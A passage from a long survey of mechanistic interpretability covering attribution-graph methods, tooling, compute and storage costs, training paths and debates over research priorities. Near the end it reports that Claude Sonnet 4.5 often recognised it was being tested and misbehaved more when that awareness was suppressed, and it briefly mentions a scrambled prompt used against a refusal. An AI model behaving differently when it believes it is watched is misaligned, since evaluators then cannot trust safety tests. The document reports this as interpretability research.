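The path is still a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it in the original model, researchers change the features in one supernode and measure the effect on the other supernodes and on the answer. In the acronym experiment, they suppressed a supernode by giving each of its features the opposite of its normal value. Consistent with the proposed path, suppressing the features for a word also suppressed those for its initial, and suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened those for "DA".

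Suppressing the single feature for A in second place had only a minor effect on the answer at the normal setting, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. The researchers often needed such strong changes, and suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also had to choose a last layer for each intervention, because the features write to many layers. The program holds the feed-forward outputs up to that layer at their altered values and lets the later ones respond. The team typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

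Some of the predictions were also almost bound to succeed. The test uses the same weights as the graph's direct edges and again freezes the attention patterns, so suppressing one feature must weaken the next roughly as the edge predicts. The effects further along the path and on the answer are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effect on the answer as the most important check. They fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

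Replacing one set of features with another gives more convincing evidence than only suppressing features, because the researchers can predict a particular new answer. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers found the corresponding California features on a prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones instead. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, which we would not expect if the intervention had simply damaged the model. The graph also has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path is only part of the explanation.

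Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The disagreement grew with each layer, so a short link in a graph is more reliable than a long chain.

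### Where two readers could differ

Reading a graph takes a series of judgements, and another reader could reasonably make some of them differently. The feature labels are the clearest example, because the team could check them on one task. For additions such as 36 + 59, a program can record a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which shows exactly what the feature responds to. When the researchers compared these records with the labels they had chosen by reading passages of text, they found many mistakes. They had labelled one feature as meaning that the sum ends in 5, because a 5 often came next in the passages, but it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, and Ameisen and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for features with less precise meanings, such as the many shades of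 refusal.

How a reader groups features into supernodes depends on how loose a match they will accept. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the team put a feature into the Jordan supernode although it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about the state's law and government. A stricter reader might have left both out. Yet some grouping seems unavoidable, because the transcoder often splits a concept into more features than an explanation needs. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them.

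Researchers reading a graph also choose what to leave out of the final diagram. In the arithmetic graphs, many features only indicate that the prompt is about numbers. The model needs them, but they do not explain how it gets the right sum, so the published diagrams omit them. The team deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour such a diagram accounts for, and the completeness figures above apply only to the larger underlying graphs. The team also did not measure how coherent the supernodes were, and left its readers to judge from the interactive graphs. In the Haiku study, the researchers began selecting even earlier, by tagging nodes that interested them so that pruning would keep them.

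### Hours, yield and the division of labour

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding a circuit takes "a few hours of human effort", even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained eye can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, and that validation can take longer. These estimates come from experienced users describing cases in which the method worked, and the researchers warn that the viewer takes time to learn.

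Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the fraction is difficult to quantify precisely. Their case studies all come from that quarter. They do not report how long they spent on failed attempts, but if those took as long as successful ones, each satisfying graph would have taken four to eight hours of reading, including the failures but not validation.

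One successful reading contradicted the researchers' guess that Haiku writes rhyming verse word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. In a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They then inserted the features for a chosen word, "rabbit" or "green", at the same point in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

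The hours spent reading graphs come on top of extensive work on the method and tools. Both papers list the same 27 authors, compared with five for the indirect-object study, and *Circuit Tracing* names eight of them as core contributors. Its contribution statement has separate headings for method development, infrastructure and tooling, the interactive viewer, case studies, writing and review, and support and leadership. The companion paper's statement uses much the same headings but lists its own case studies separately from those in the methods paper. Other teams at Anthropic trained the two models and ran the computing cluster. Lindsey and colleagues count the viewer among their most important contributions, because they found the raw graphs of little use without one. Neither paper reports the hours spent building the tools, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out the total labour behind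 an explained prompt.

### What the graphs leave out

Because the program freezes the attention patterns, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For some prompts, the reason is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". An induction head finds the name by attending to what followed "Aunt" earlier, but the graph shows only that the answer is "Sally" because "Sally" occurred before. Researchers had already explained induction with older methods, so the new method explains less than those did on this prompt. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and leaves out how the model recognised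 1945 as correct. Working by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but much of their account of the mechanism remained conjecture.

Reconstruction errors can hide a mechanism altogether. In one test, a user wrote in scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku for a program to search for passwords, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder probably did badly because such text is rare in its training data. This is a serious weakness for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which often use unusual text.

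A feature can also matter when it is inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress them and it answers. A standard graph shows only active features, so it leaves this step out. The researchers found it by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, which is close to the older practice of writing matched prompts.

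The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths may leave out steps that the original model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other in turn over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If the original model does use it, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though its output is correct.

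Longer prompts are even harder to analyze because their graphs have more nodes and edges. Tracing only the most influential nodes can save computing time, but a person still has to read the resulting graph. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that analyzing the thousands of words in a modern model's written reasoning would require a better method and perhaps AI help interpreting the results.

### Circuits in ordinary neurons

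Anthropic (2025) released an open-source version of the method in May of that year, with a public viewer on the website Neuronpedia. Several organisations have replicated the approach. One replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, applied it to a case that researchers already understood.

A more basic challenge concerns the transcoder, the part of the preparation that takes the most resources. Ameisen and colleagues found that it did better than the model's own neurons on all their measures. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, objected that this comparison had selected neurons by how active they were, rather than by their estimated effect on the output. They argue that neurons selected by effect give circuits as small and as faithful as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

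They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The prompts came in pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". On each of four versions of the task, a program ranked the neurons on 300 pairs, and the researchers tested the resulting circuit on 40 others. Two changes to earlier practice made the difference:

- They used the activations of the neurons themselves. Earlier studies had used the output of the feed-forward sublayer, in which a matrix has already mixed the neurons together. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
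- They estimated each neuron's effect with a method called RelP, which needs one backward pass through a version of the model with its nonlinear operations replaced by linear ones. The usual method needed ten passes in their experiments and gave less accurate rankings.

With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. The model's preference for the right verb remained after mean ablation of all the other neurons, while mean ablation of the 200 nearly eliminated it.

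Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of the same model. A program found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. The researchers picked out 23 whose descriptions, written earlier by a language model, seemed particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched the supernodes from Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggested. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

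The same steps turned up in a different model and without a transcoder, which is striking, but the comparison has limits. The researchers knew which groups the earlier study had found, and they selected the 23 neurons partly because the neurons' descriptions made sense. The agreement task is also narrow, and the researchers measured neurons against sparse autoencoders, not the cross-layer transcoder. The result therefore does not contradict Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoder features are easier to interpret than neurons across general text, but it weakens the assumption that researchers have to train a transcoder before they can trace a circuit.

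Working with neurons also removes the error terms, since neurons are parts of the model and don't need to be reconstructed. The blind spot about attention remains, because RelP freezes the attention patterns too. Using neurons doesn't reduce the reader's work either. Keeping more than 80 per cent of the behaviour on the agreement task took roughly 100,000 connections, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They have since built a program that groups and describes the neurons automatically.

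## Engineering records: software, computing and storage

Arora and colleagues did not use a transcoder, but they still needed software that could copy activations out of a running model and put altered ones back. The usual programs for running a language model return its predictions and discard the activations. Researchers therefore rely on several more layers of software, and for large models they also have to move and store a lot of data.

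### Getting activations out of a model

A hook is a short function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point in its computation. It can save the activation there or replace it, as ablation and patching require. TransformerLens, an open-source library, puts hooks with the same names at the same points in every model it supports. An example in the library's migration guide uses about ten lines of code to load GPT-2, run a sentence through it and retrieve one layer's attention pattern. Without the library, a researcher would have to find the right points in each model's own code.

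The maintainers do that work instead. Before version 3.0, they rewrote every architecture inside the library, and any difference from the original could cause a bug. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding models the biggest pain point of the older versions. The new version, released in April 2026 after more than a year of work, keeps the original code and attaches the hooks through a separate adapter for each architecture. It supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 began with roughly two dozen model families. The project has few people and little money. Larson became the main maintainer two months before the release, and a $10,000 funding request on Manifund was for his predecessor's work on the redesign.

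An upgrade can also change what a researcher measures. Older versions of TransformerLens rearranged a model's weights on loading, which leaves its predictions the same but alters the activations. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for them to be rearranged. Rounding is another source of error, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, a tiny difference can send a token to a different subnetwork, which makes the error larger. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, compared a new engine with existing ones on more than 50 models and found several cases where the existing engines gave wrong outputs. Lin also reports that the new engine has over 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, though this is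 the developer's own measurement.

Researchers whose computers cannot hold a model need access to larger hardware as well as a good library. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a library, nnsight, and a shared computing service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Researchers write an experiment with nnsight, and NDIF can run it on its own servers, where the model is already loaded. This saves them from buying and maintaining the hardware, but it works only for models whose developers have released the weights.

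### Features, labels and graphs

SAELens is a library for training sparse autoencoders. It supplies the training program, so researchers can choose among several designs and settings without writing their own code. The organisation that maintains SAELens also runs Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse the features that autoencoders learn. Each feature has a page with the passages that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and a box for trying new text. Many also have a label that a language model wrote. Once someone has uploaded a set of features, other researchers don't need to collect those passages themselves.

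Neuronpedia now holds more than five terabytes of data. Users can search over 50 million features, either by the meaning of their labels or by running a passage through the model to see which features activate. It held about four terabytes when Lin announced the release of its code in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). Its funders include Anthropic, and it hosts several of Anthropic's methods.

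Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) built *circuit-tracer*, a library that computes an attribution graph from a single prompt, prunes it, displays it in a viewer and runs follow-up interventions. Earlier open-source work on feature circuits had only covered models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it required a set of prompts and a measure of success for each task. The new library handled models of up to 14 billion parameters. Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them only when needed. A graphics processor (GPU) with 15 GB of memory is therefore enough to run it on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and Google's Colab service provides one for free.

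Hanna and colleagues used the library to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B and got the same result as on Haiku. The library removed the need for programming in a project of this kind, but they still had to read and label the features by hand, and they describe labelling and grouping as highly manual.

Circuits made of heads and neurons have their own tools, often with a separate code repository for each paper and incompatible formats. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 search methods, six kinds of check and seven applications in a library called CircuitKIT, where they all read and write the same record of a circuit. This makes comparison fairer. Changing the kind of ablation can reverse the ranking of two search methods by faithfulness, so scores from different papers are not comparable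 if each repository fixes its own choice. The library is still young, and seven of the 13 search methods have been validated only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task.

Another obstacle, according to Seth and colleagues, is the shortage of well-formed prompt pairs, which most of the search methods require. The indirect-object task comes with such pairs, but a company's spreadsheet of questions and answers doesn't, and they think this has largely confined circuit searches to a few standard tasks. CircuitKIT can build the altered prompt in each pair from a template and check that the two prompts line up. For data with no natural counterpart, it offers two methods that use only clean prompts. The researcher still has to decide which contrast is worth studying.

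### Saving activations or computing them again

An autoencoder may need billions of activations as training data. Suppose a model's residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, and a program saves each number in 2 bytes:

8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes, or about 16 kB per token

16 kB × 1 billion tokens = about 16 TB

That figure is for one layer. Saving the stream after each of 80 layers would take about 1.3 petabytes (PB), or 1,300 TB, whereas the text would fit in a few gigabytes.

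For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma 2 models. They stored each number in 4 bytes, and the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TB. Activations from every layer and sublayer of two models took up about 17 PB in total.

The alternative is to run the model again whenever the autoencoder needs data, and keep nothing. Let G be the cost of computing the activations once, S the cost of storing them, and k the number of separate occasions on which researchers train on them:

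cost of saving = G + S

cost of recomputing = k × G

Lieberum and colleagues estimated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. If generating them costs G and storing them costs a tenth of that, generating them once and storing them costs 1.1G. Generating them afresh for each use is slightly cheaper for a single use, at G, but five uses cost 5G, more than four times as much as storing them. The team stored its activations because it expected to retrain often with different settings. A team that knew all its settings in advance could train every autoencoder at once on a single stream of activations, without storing any.

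Saving also requires fast disks. An autoencoder is so small that it processes each batch almost immediately, so training just one on the 9-billion-parameter model meant reading more than a gigabyte per second. Lieberum and colleagues had to build shared servers that read the data once and passed it to several training jobs.

Groups without the storage equipment to save activations can recompute them instead. *Llama Scope* (2024) did this to train 256 autoencoders on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that one Nvidia A100 GPU is enough to train autoencoders this way on a model of that size, whereas saving the activations would need about 2 TB of storage and disks that read 500 MB per second. However, recomputing means repeating work whenever someone wants autoencoders of several sizes for the same layer.

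### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Activations are saved in the order of the text, so neighbouring ones tend to be alike, and unless they are shuffled an autoencoder could learn patterns that exist only because of the order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how its team shuffled them in 2023. At first the data fitted on one GPU and was easy to shuffle. When it became too large for that, the engineers chose a method they could write quickly. They divided the shuffled output among many jobs, each of which read the whole dataset to pick out its own share. This took hours, and later days. By the time of the team's first large paper on sparse autoencoders, the dataset had grown to 100 billion activations of 1 kB each, or 100 TB.

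The replacement works in passes. Each job reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, though their contents still need to be shuffled together. Each pass therefore makes the remaining shuffles 100 times smaller, until each one fits in a single machine's memory.

If a job can hold 100 GB, as in Anthropic's example, the old method would need 1,000 jobs to shuffle 100 TB. Each job would read all 100 TB, for a total of 100,000 TB. Three passes of the new method read about 300 TB. Other teams have shuffled less thoroughly. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in groups of about a million activations and guessed that a perfect shuffle would hardly improve the results, but they did not test this.

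Anthropic's engineers also had to prepare the pages people use to read the features. They wanted examples from 100 million tokens for each of several million features, and a full table of tokens and features would have had hundreds of trillions of entries. Each job therefore took one slice of the text and one slice of the features and kept only the strongest examples and a random sample of weaker ones, and other jobs merged these lists. Finding the surrounding words was harder because the chosen examples were scattered across the dataset, so the engineers added a step that sorted the activations by the features that needed them.

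These are ordinary data engineering problems, and Anthropic says better solutions exist. The team, which had 18 members in June 2024, wrote the post to recruit engineers, so it had reason to stress how much engineering there was to do. The team does not say how many hours the work took.

### A trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is a later account from a company that sells interpretability work and was also hiring. Its engineers collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. They wanted activations for 3 billion tokens, which would take up about 33 TB after compression. A naive approach, which they say runs at 100 tokens per second, would have taken about a year.

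Goodfire modified SGLang, a program that companies use to serve large models to many users. Such programs gain speed by joining unrelated texts into one long batch, cutting long texts into pieces and dividing the model among several GPUs. Researchers can't use a saved activation unless they know which word of which text it came from, so Goodfire's software had to record enough information to trace each activation back to its source.

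The engineers also had to keep disk writes from slowing the model. Their program first copied each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, which was quick. A separate process moved it to main memory, and another sorted it, compressed it and wrote it to disk while the model kept running. They copied each activation at a point where the eight GPUs had already combined their results, so they didn't have to assemble it themselves.

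Each group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten groups finished in six hours. The total of 480 GPU-hours is small compared with the compute needed to train a large model. Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on the data and used its features to steer the model's reasoning. The post gives examples but no measurements of the features' quality, and it omits the engineers' hours and the compute used to train the autoencoder.

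### The size of the largest feature sets

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, first published in 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes similar work on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind aimed for breadth, with autoencoders throughout its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to the Gemma 3 family.

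| Work | Model | Where in the model | Published scale | Can outsiders run the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | One layer | 16 million features, 40 billion tokens of text | No |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | Three sets, the largest with 34 million features | No |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B, with parts of 27B | Every layer and sublayer of the smaller two | Over 30 million features, about 20 PB of activations | Yes |
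| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Every layer and sublayer | Over 1 trillion trained parameters, about 110 PB of data | Yes |

The totals for Gemma 3 come from Google DeepMind (2025), which believed its open release of interpretability tools was the largest by any AI laboratory up to then.

Templeton and colleagues point out that the computing needed to train an autoencoder grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Autoencoders with more features also need more steps. On GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the amount of text needed for training to level off grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Together, these findings imply that computing grows roughly as the number of features to the power 1.65, so ten times the features would take about 45 times the computing.

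Some of that computing is wasted. Of the 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, 65 per cent were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary by changing the starting weights and adding a term to the loss that makes dead features active again. They also saved computing by skipping multiplications by zero, since only a few features are active at once. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the earlier version of their paper, reports a theoretical reduction of up to sixfold.

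Based on figures from Lieberum and colleagues, training one autoencoder with 131,000 features took roughly 24 hours, not counting the time to generate the activations. Each batch of 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, and the eight billion training tokens made about 1.95 million batches. Many laboratories could train one such autoencoder, but the whole release contains more than 2,000, of various sizes, and took over a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its large model of 2020.

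Cross-layer transcoders are harder still, because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. A model with 26 layers needs 26 sets of output weights for ordinary transcoders and 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 for a cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the amount of computing with a simple program. By skipping zeros, they made the computing grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but they still had to spread the weights over many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, of 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For every model in the family, they trained a less demanding variant that covers four chosen layers. Hanna and colleagues likewise offered cross-layer transcoders for models of 1 and 2 billion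 parameters, and used a separate transcoder per layer for models of up to 14 billion.

### Who can study which models

Someone with only a web browser can make attribution graphs of small open models on Neuronpedia. An academic group with one good GPU can train autoencoders for a model of about 8 billion parameters, or download finished ones for larger models. Neuronpedia lists models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Lieberum and colleagues released their autoencoders because the cost of training a full set had limited what researchers outside industry could attempt.

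Users of a downloaded set of sparse autoencoders depend on its documentation. The makers of Qwen Scope, a set for Alibaba's Qwen models, removed unusually large activations before training but did not specify the cut-off. To test the set, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) had to try cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size.

Outsiders with several GPUs and the engineers to run them can study the largest open models, as Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking shows. They cannot buy access to the activations of closed models. OpenAI released its code, its autoencoders for GPT-2 small and a viewer for GPT-4's features, so outsiders can look at those features but cannot run new experiments on the model. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, for safety and competitive reasons, and left the units off some of their graphs. Neuronpedia displays Anthropic's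 attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone can regroup the features in those graphs and dispute the labels, but only Anthropic can trace a new prompt or test a rival explanation on the model.

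## Practitioners' accounts: skills, training and priorities

Free software and open models save researchers much of the programming, but researchers still have to decide what to try and whether to believe the result. Most of what they have written about these skills is personal testimony. The fullest account is a September 2025 guide for newcomers by Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda calls the guide highly opinionated and also uses it to invite readers to apply to be mentored by him.

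### Four phases of a project

Nanda divides a project into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. Ideation means choosing a problem. During exploration, the researcher has no firm hypothesis and tries things to find out which questions are worth asking. Understanding begins once the researcher has a specific hypothesis to test. In distillation, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims, gathers enough evidence to convince others, and writes them up.

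Nanda says exploration often takes more than half of a project. He advises beginners to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours, and more experienced researchers to consider dropping the project if they have learned nothing in two days. The curve detector work by Olah's team belongs mostly to the understanding phase.

He also sorts the skills by how quickly people get feedback on their work, and recommends learning those with quick feedback first.

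| Feedback comes within | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Grasping the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to abandon a direction; recognising a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good problems |

A beginner can put off learning to find good problems by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor, but learning to interpret results is harder to put off. Although an experiment takes minutes to run, Nanda thinks people are slow to learn to notice when a result doesn't support their claim, because an experiment can run without errors and still give a misleading result.

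### What goes wrong when a skill is missing

Nanda considers linear algebra by far the most valuable mathematics for this work, and wants newcomers to build a small transformer themselves. Knowing how transformers behave helps a researcher avoid mistakes such as including the first token of a prompt in an average, since activations there are often far larger than elsewhere. If a component's activation is 100 at the first token and 1 at each of the next nine, the average is 10.9. A researcher who used that average for mean ablation would replace the component's activations with a value it never produces in that prompt.

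Software mistakes can be hard to notice. Each family of chat models expects its own markers around the user's messages. If a researcher uses the wrong ones, the model may still answer, but somewhat worse, and the researcher may unknowingly be studying the effects of this mistake. Nanda suggests checking the model's scores against its developer's official results. He also advises rewriting important experiments by hand if a language model wrote most of the code. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising applicants.

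Designing controls is a separate skill. RMU is a method for making a model forget chosen knowledge, and its developers believed it worked by using a meaningful direction in the activations. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the added vector was so large that it broke the model whatever its direction. The developers could have discovered this by testing a random vector of the same size as a control.

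Some models also require knowledge of the subject they handle. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A person might expect it to carry digits, and would look in vain for the parts that do so. The network had instead learned to treat numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 + 5 becomes 270 + 150 = 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network could do this with sines and cosines, using identities such as

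cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nanda was among the researchers who understood the method only in retrospect, yet he advises newcomers not to study mathematics much beyond linear algebra and a few basics. This is probably sensible for a first project, but newcomers may have to learn the relevant mathematics partway through.

Even a well-equipped researcher can accept an explanation because it is appealing. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a 2021 case in which researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT and found a convincing pattern. When they used a different collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences.

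Nanda tells newcomers to treat excitement as a reason for doubt, because few true results are exciting and a fair number of false ones are. As an invented example, suppose 30 of 100 results are true, and 3 of the true ones and 21 of the false ones look exciting. Then only one in eight exciting results is true, compared with 30% of all results. Nanda also doubts his own work, and suspects that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

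### How long the training takes

Nanda recommends spending at most one full-time month, or about 200 hours, on the basics, followed by two to four weeks of practice projects lasting one to five days each. After that, Nanda recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and dropping each project at the end unless it is going very well. On this schedule, a full-time learner would begin more serious work after six to eight weeks. For someone with one eight-hour day a week, 200 hours on the basics alone would take 25 weeks. Nanda gives no figures for how many people keep to this schedule.

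ARENA, a five-week training programme in London, had 571 applicants for its May and June 2026 intake, and 26 people finished. One week covers transformers and interpretability, including induction heads, the indirect-object circuit and attribution graphs. Participants rated their competence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and a little over 6 afterwards. Their confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9. They estimated that learning the whole course on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. In an earlier intake, which took a four-week version, participants' rating of their competence in interpretability rose from 3.4 to 6.1, and they estimated that private study would have taken 9.3 weeks.

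The similarity suggests that people consistently feel they have learned something, but they rated their own progress and there was no comparison group. They had also passed a coding test and an interview, so their progress may not be typical. One participant thought the main benefit was not speed but the structure and motivation to study at all. A slower route also seems workable for committed people. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 2025 course in Sydney and Melbourne that taught ARENA's material over 14 full Saturdays, with private study in between. Of its 21 participants, 19 finished.

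Learning to do research takes longer and usually involves a mentor. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, offered 12-week places in summer 2026, with a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. Nanda reports that people he has mentored there, some new to the field, have often published at a leading conference within a few months. These were strong applicants with an experienced supervisor, so their results don't show what a person could do alone.

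An unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions gives a rare indication of how selectors weigh different skills. For experimental research of all kinds, research skills made up 50 per cent of an applicant's score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The technical share consisted of machine-learning and software engineering (28 per cent of the total) and mathematics (7 per cent).

The analysis also covers a 2025 survey of 123 former fellows. Successful fellows were more likely to reply, according to the analysis. Its summary states that respondents credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but its table lists improved research or technical skill first, with 32 mentions, ahead of a stronger résumé with 30 and professional connections with 24.

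### An agenda without an order of priority

Practitioners disagree more sharply about which problems are worth working on. The closest thing to a shared agenda is a January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, which has 29 authors from companies, universities and non-profits. It lists open problems in three areas: the field's methods, their applications, and the field's relation to policy and society. The applications include monitoring AI systems for dangerous reasoning, predicting how they will act in new situations, and extracting scientific knowledge from them.

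The review defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. People who want a complete explanation and people who only want a useful tool can both accept this definition, but the review doesn't settle which aim should come first. It combines its authors' views without claiming that each author agrees with all of it, and Nanda, one of the authors, warns readers not to defer to it too much.

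The people who have argued most publicly about priorities are defending their own choices. Hendrycks has worked on a rival approach, Google DeepMind was explaining a change in its research, and the main reply to Google DeepMind came from a researcher whose project pursues the ambitious goal of full reverse-engineering. Their accounts are good evidence of what they tried and why they changed course, but weaker evidence about the field. There is little survey data on how researchers divide their time, and Google DeepMind finds it hard to tell whether too many people are attempting full reverse-engineering.

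### The charge of poor returns

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They point out that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, while a person wants an explanation that fits in a paragraph, which is about a kilobyte. Reducing even one terabyte to that size means shrinking it a billionfold. They expect such a summary to lose the rare cases in which safety failures often occur. They add that if a short explanation were enough, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model.

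This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against explaining a single behaviour, though such an explanation may not hold for other prompts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is based on the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also mention a test in which sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. They call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and want the field to receive fewer resources. They favour representation engineering instead, which studies and alters patterns across many neurons without first tracing circuits.

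They refer to millions of dollars and more than a decade of work but give no total for the money or the hours, so nobody can calculate a rate of return from their article. They also cite only disappointments. They open by saying that Google DeepMind gave mechanistic interpretability a lower priority in March 2025, but later explain that the change concerned sparse autoencoders.

### Choosing problems by practical payoff

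The Google DeepMind team came to agree with part of this criticism. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announces that the team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, backup components make ablation results hard to interpret, and newer models work through long chains of reasoning and tool use. The team still maintains that partial understanding has been useful, and its main example is Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

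The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to obtain a steering vector, a direction that they could add to or subtract from the activations while the model ran. When they subtracted the vector to make the model less aware of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. The rate might also have risen because the vector itself contained something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doubts this but considers it important to check.

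*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a team that wants projects to have a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that stands in for a safety problem expected in future ones. The team regrets spending much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, because a smaller error did not show what the autoencoders could be used for. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to see some sign of success within two weeks. The paper recommends extending that period at most once if no proxy task has emerged.

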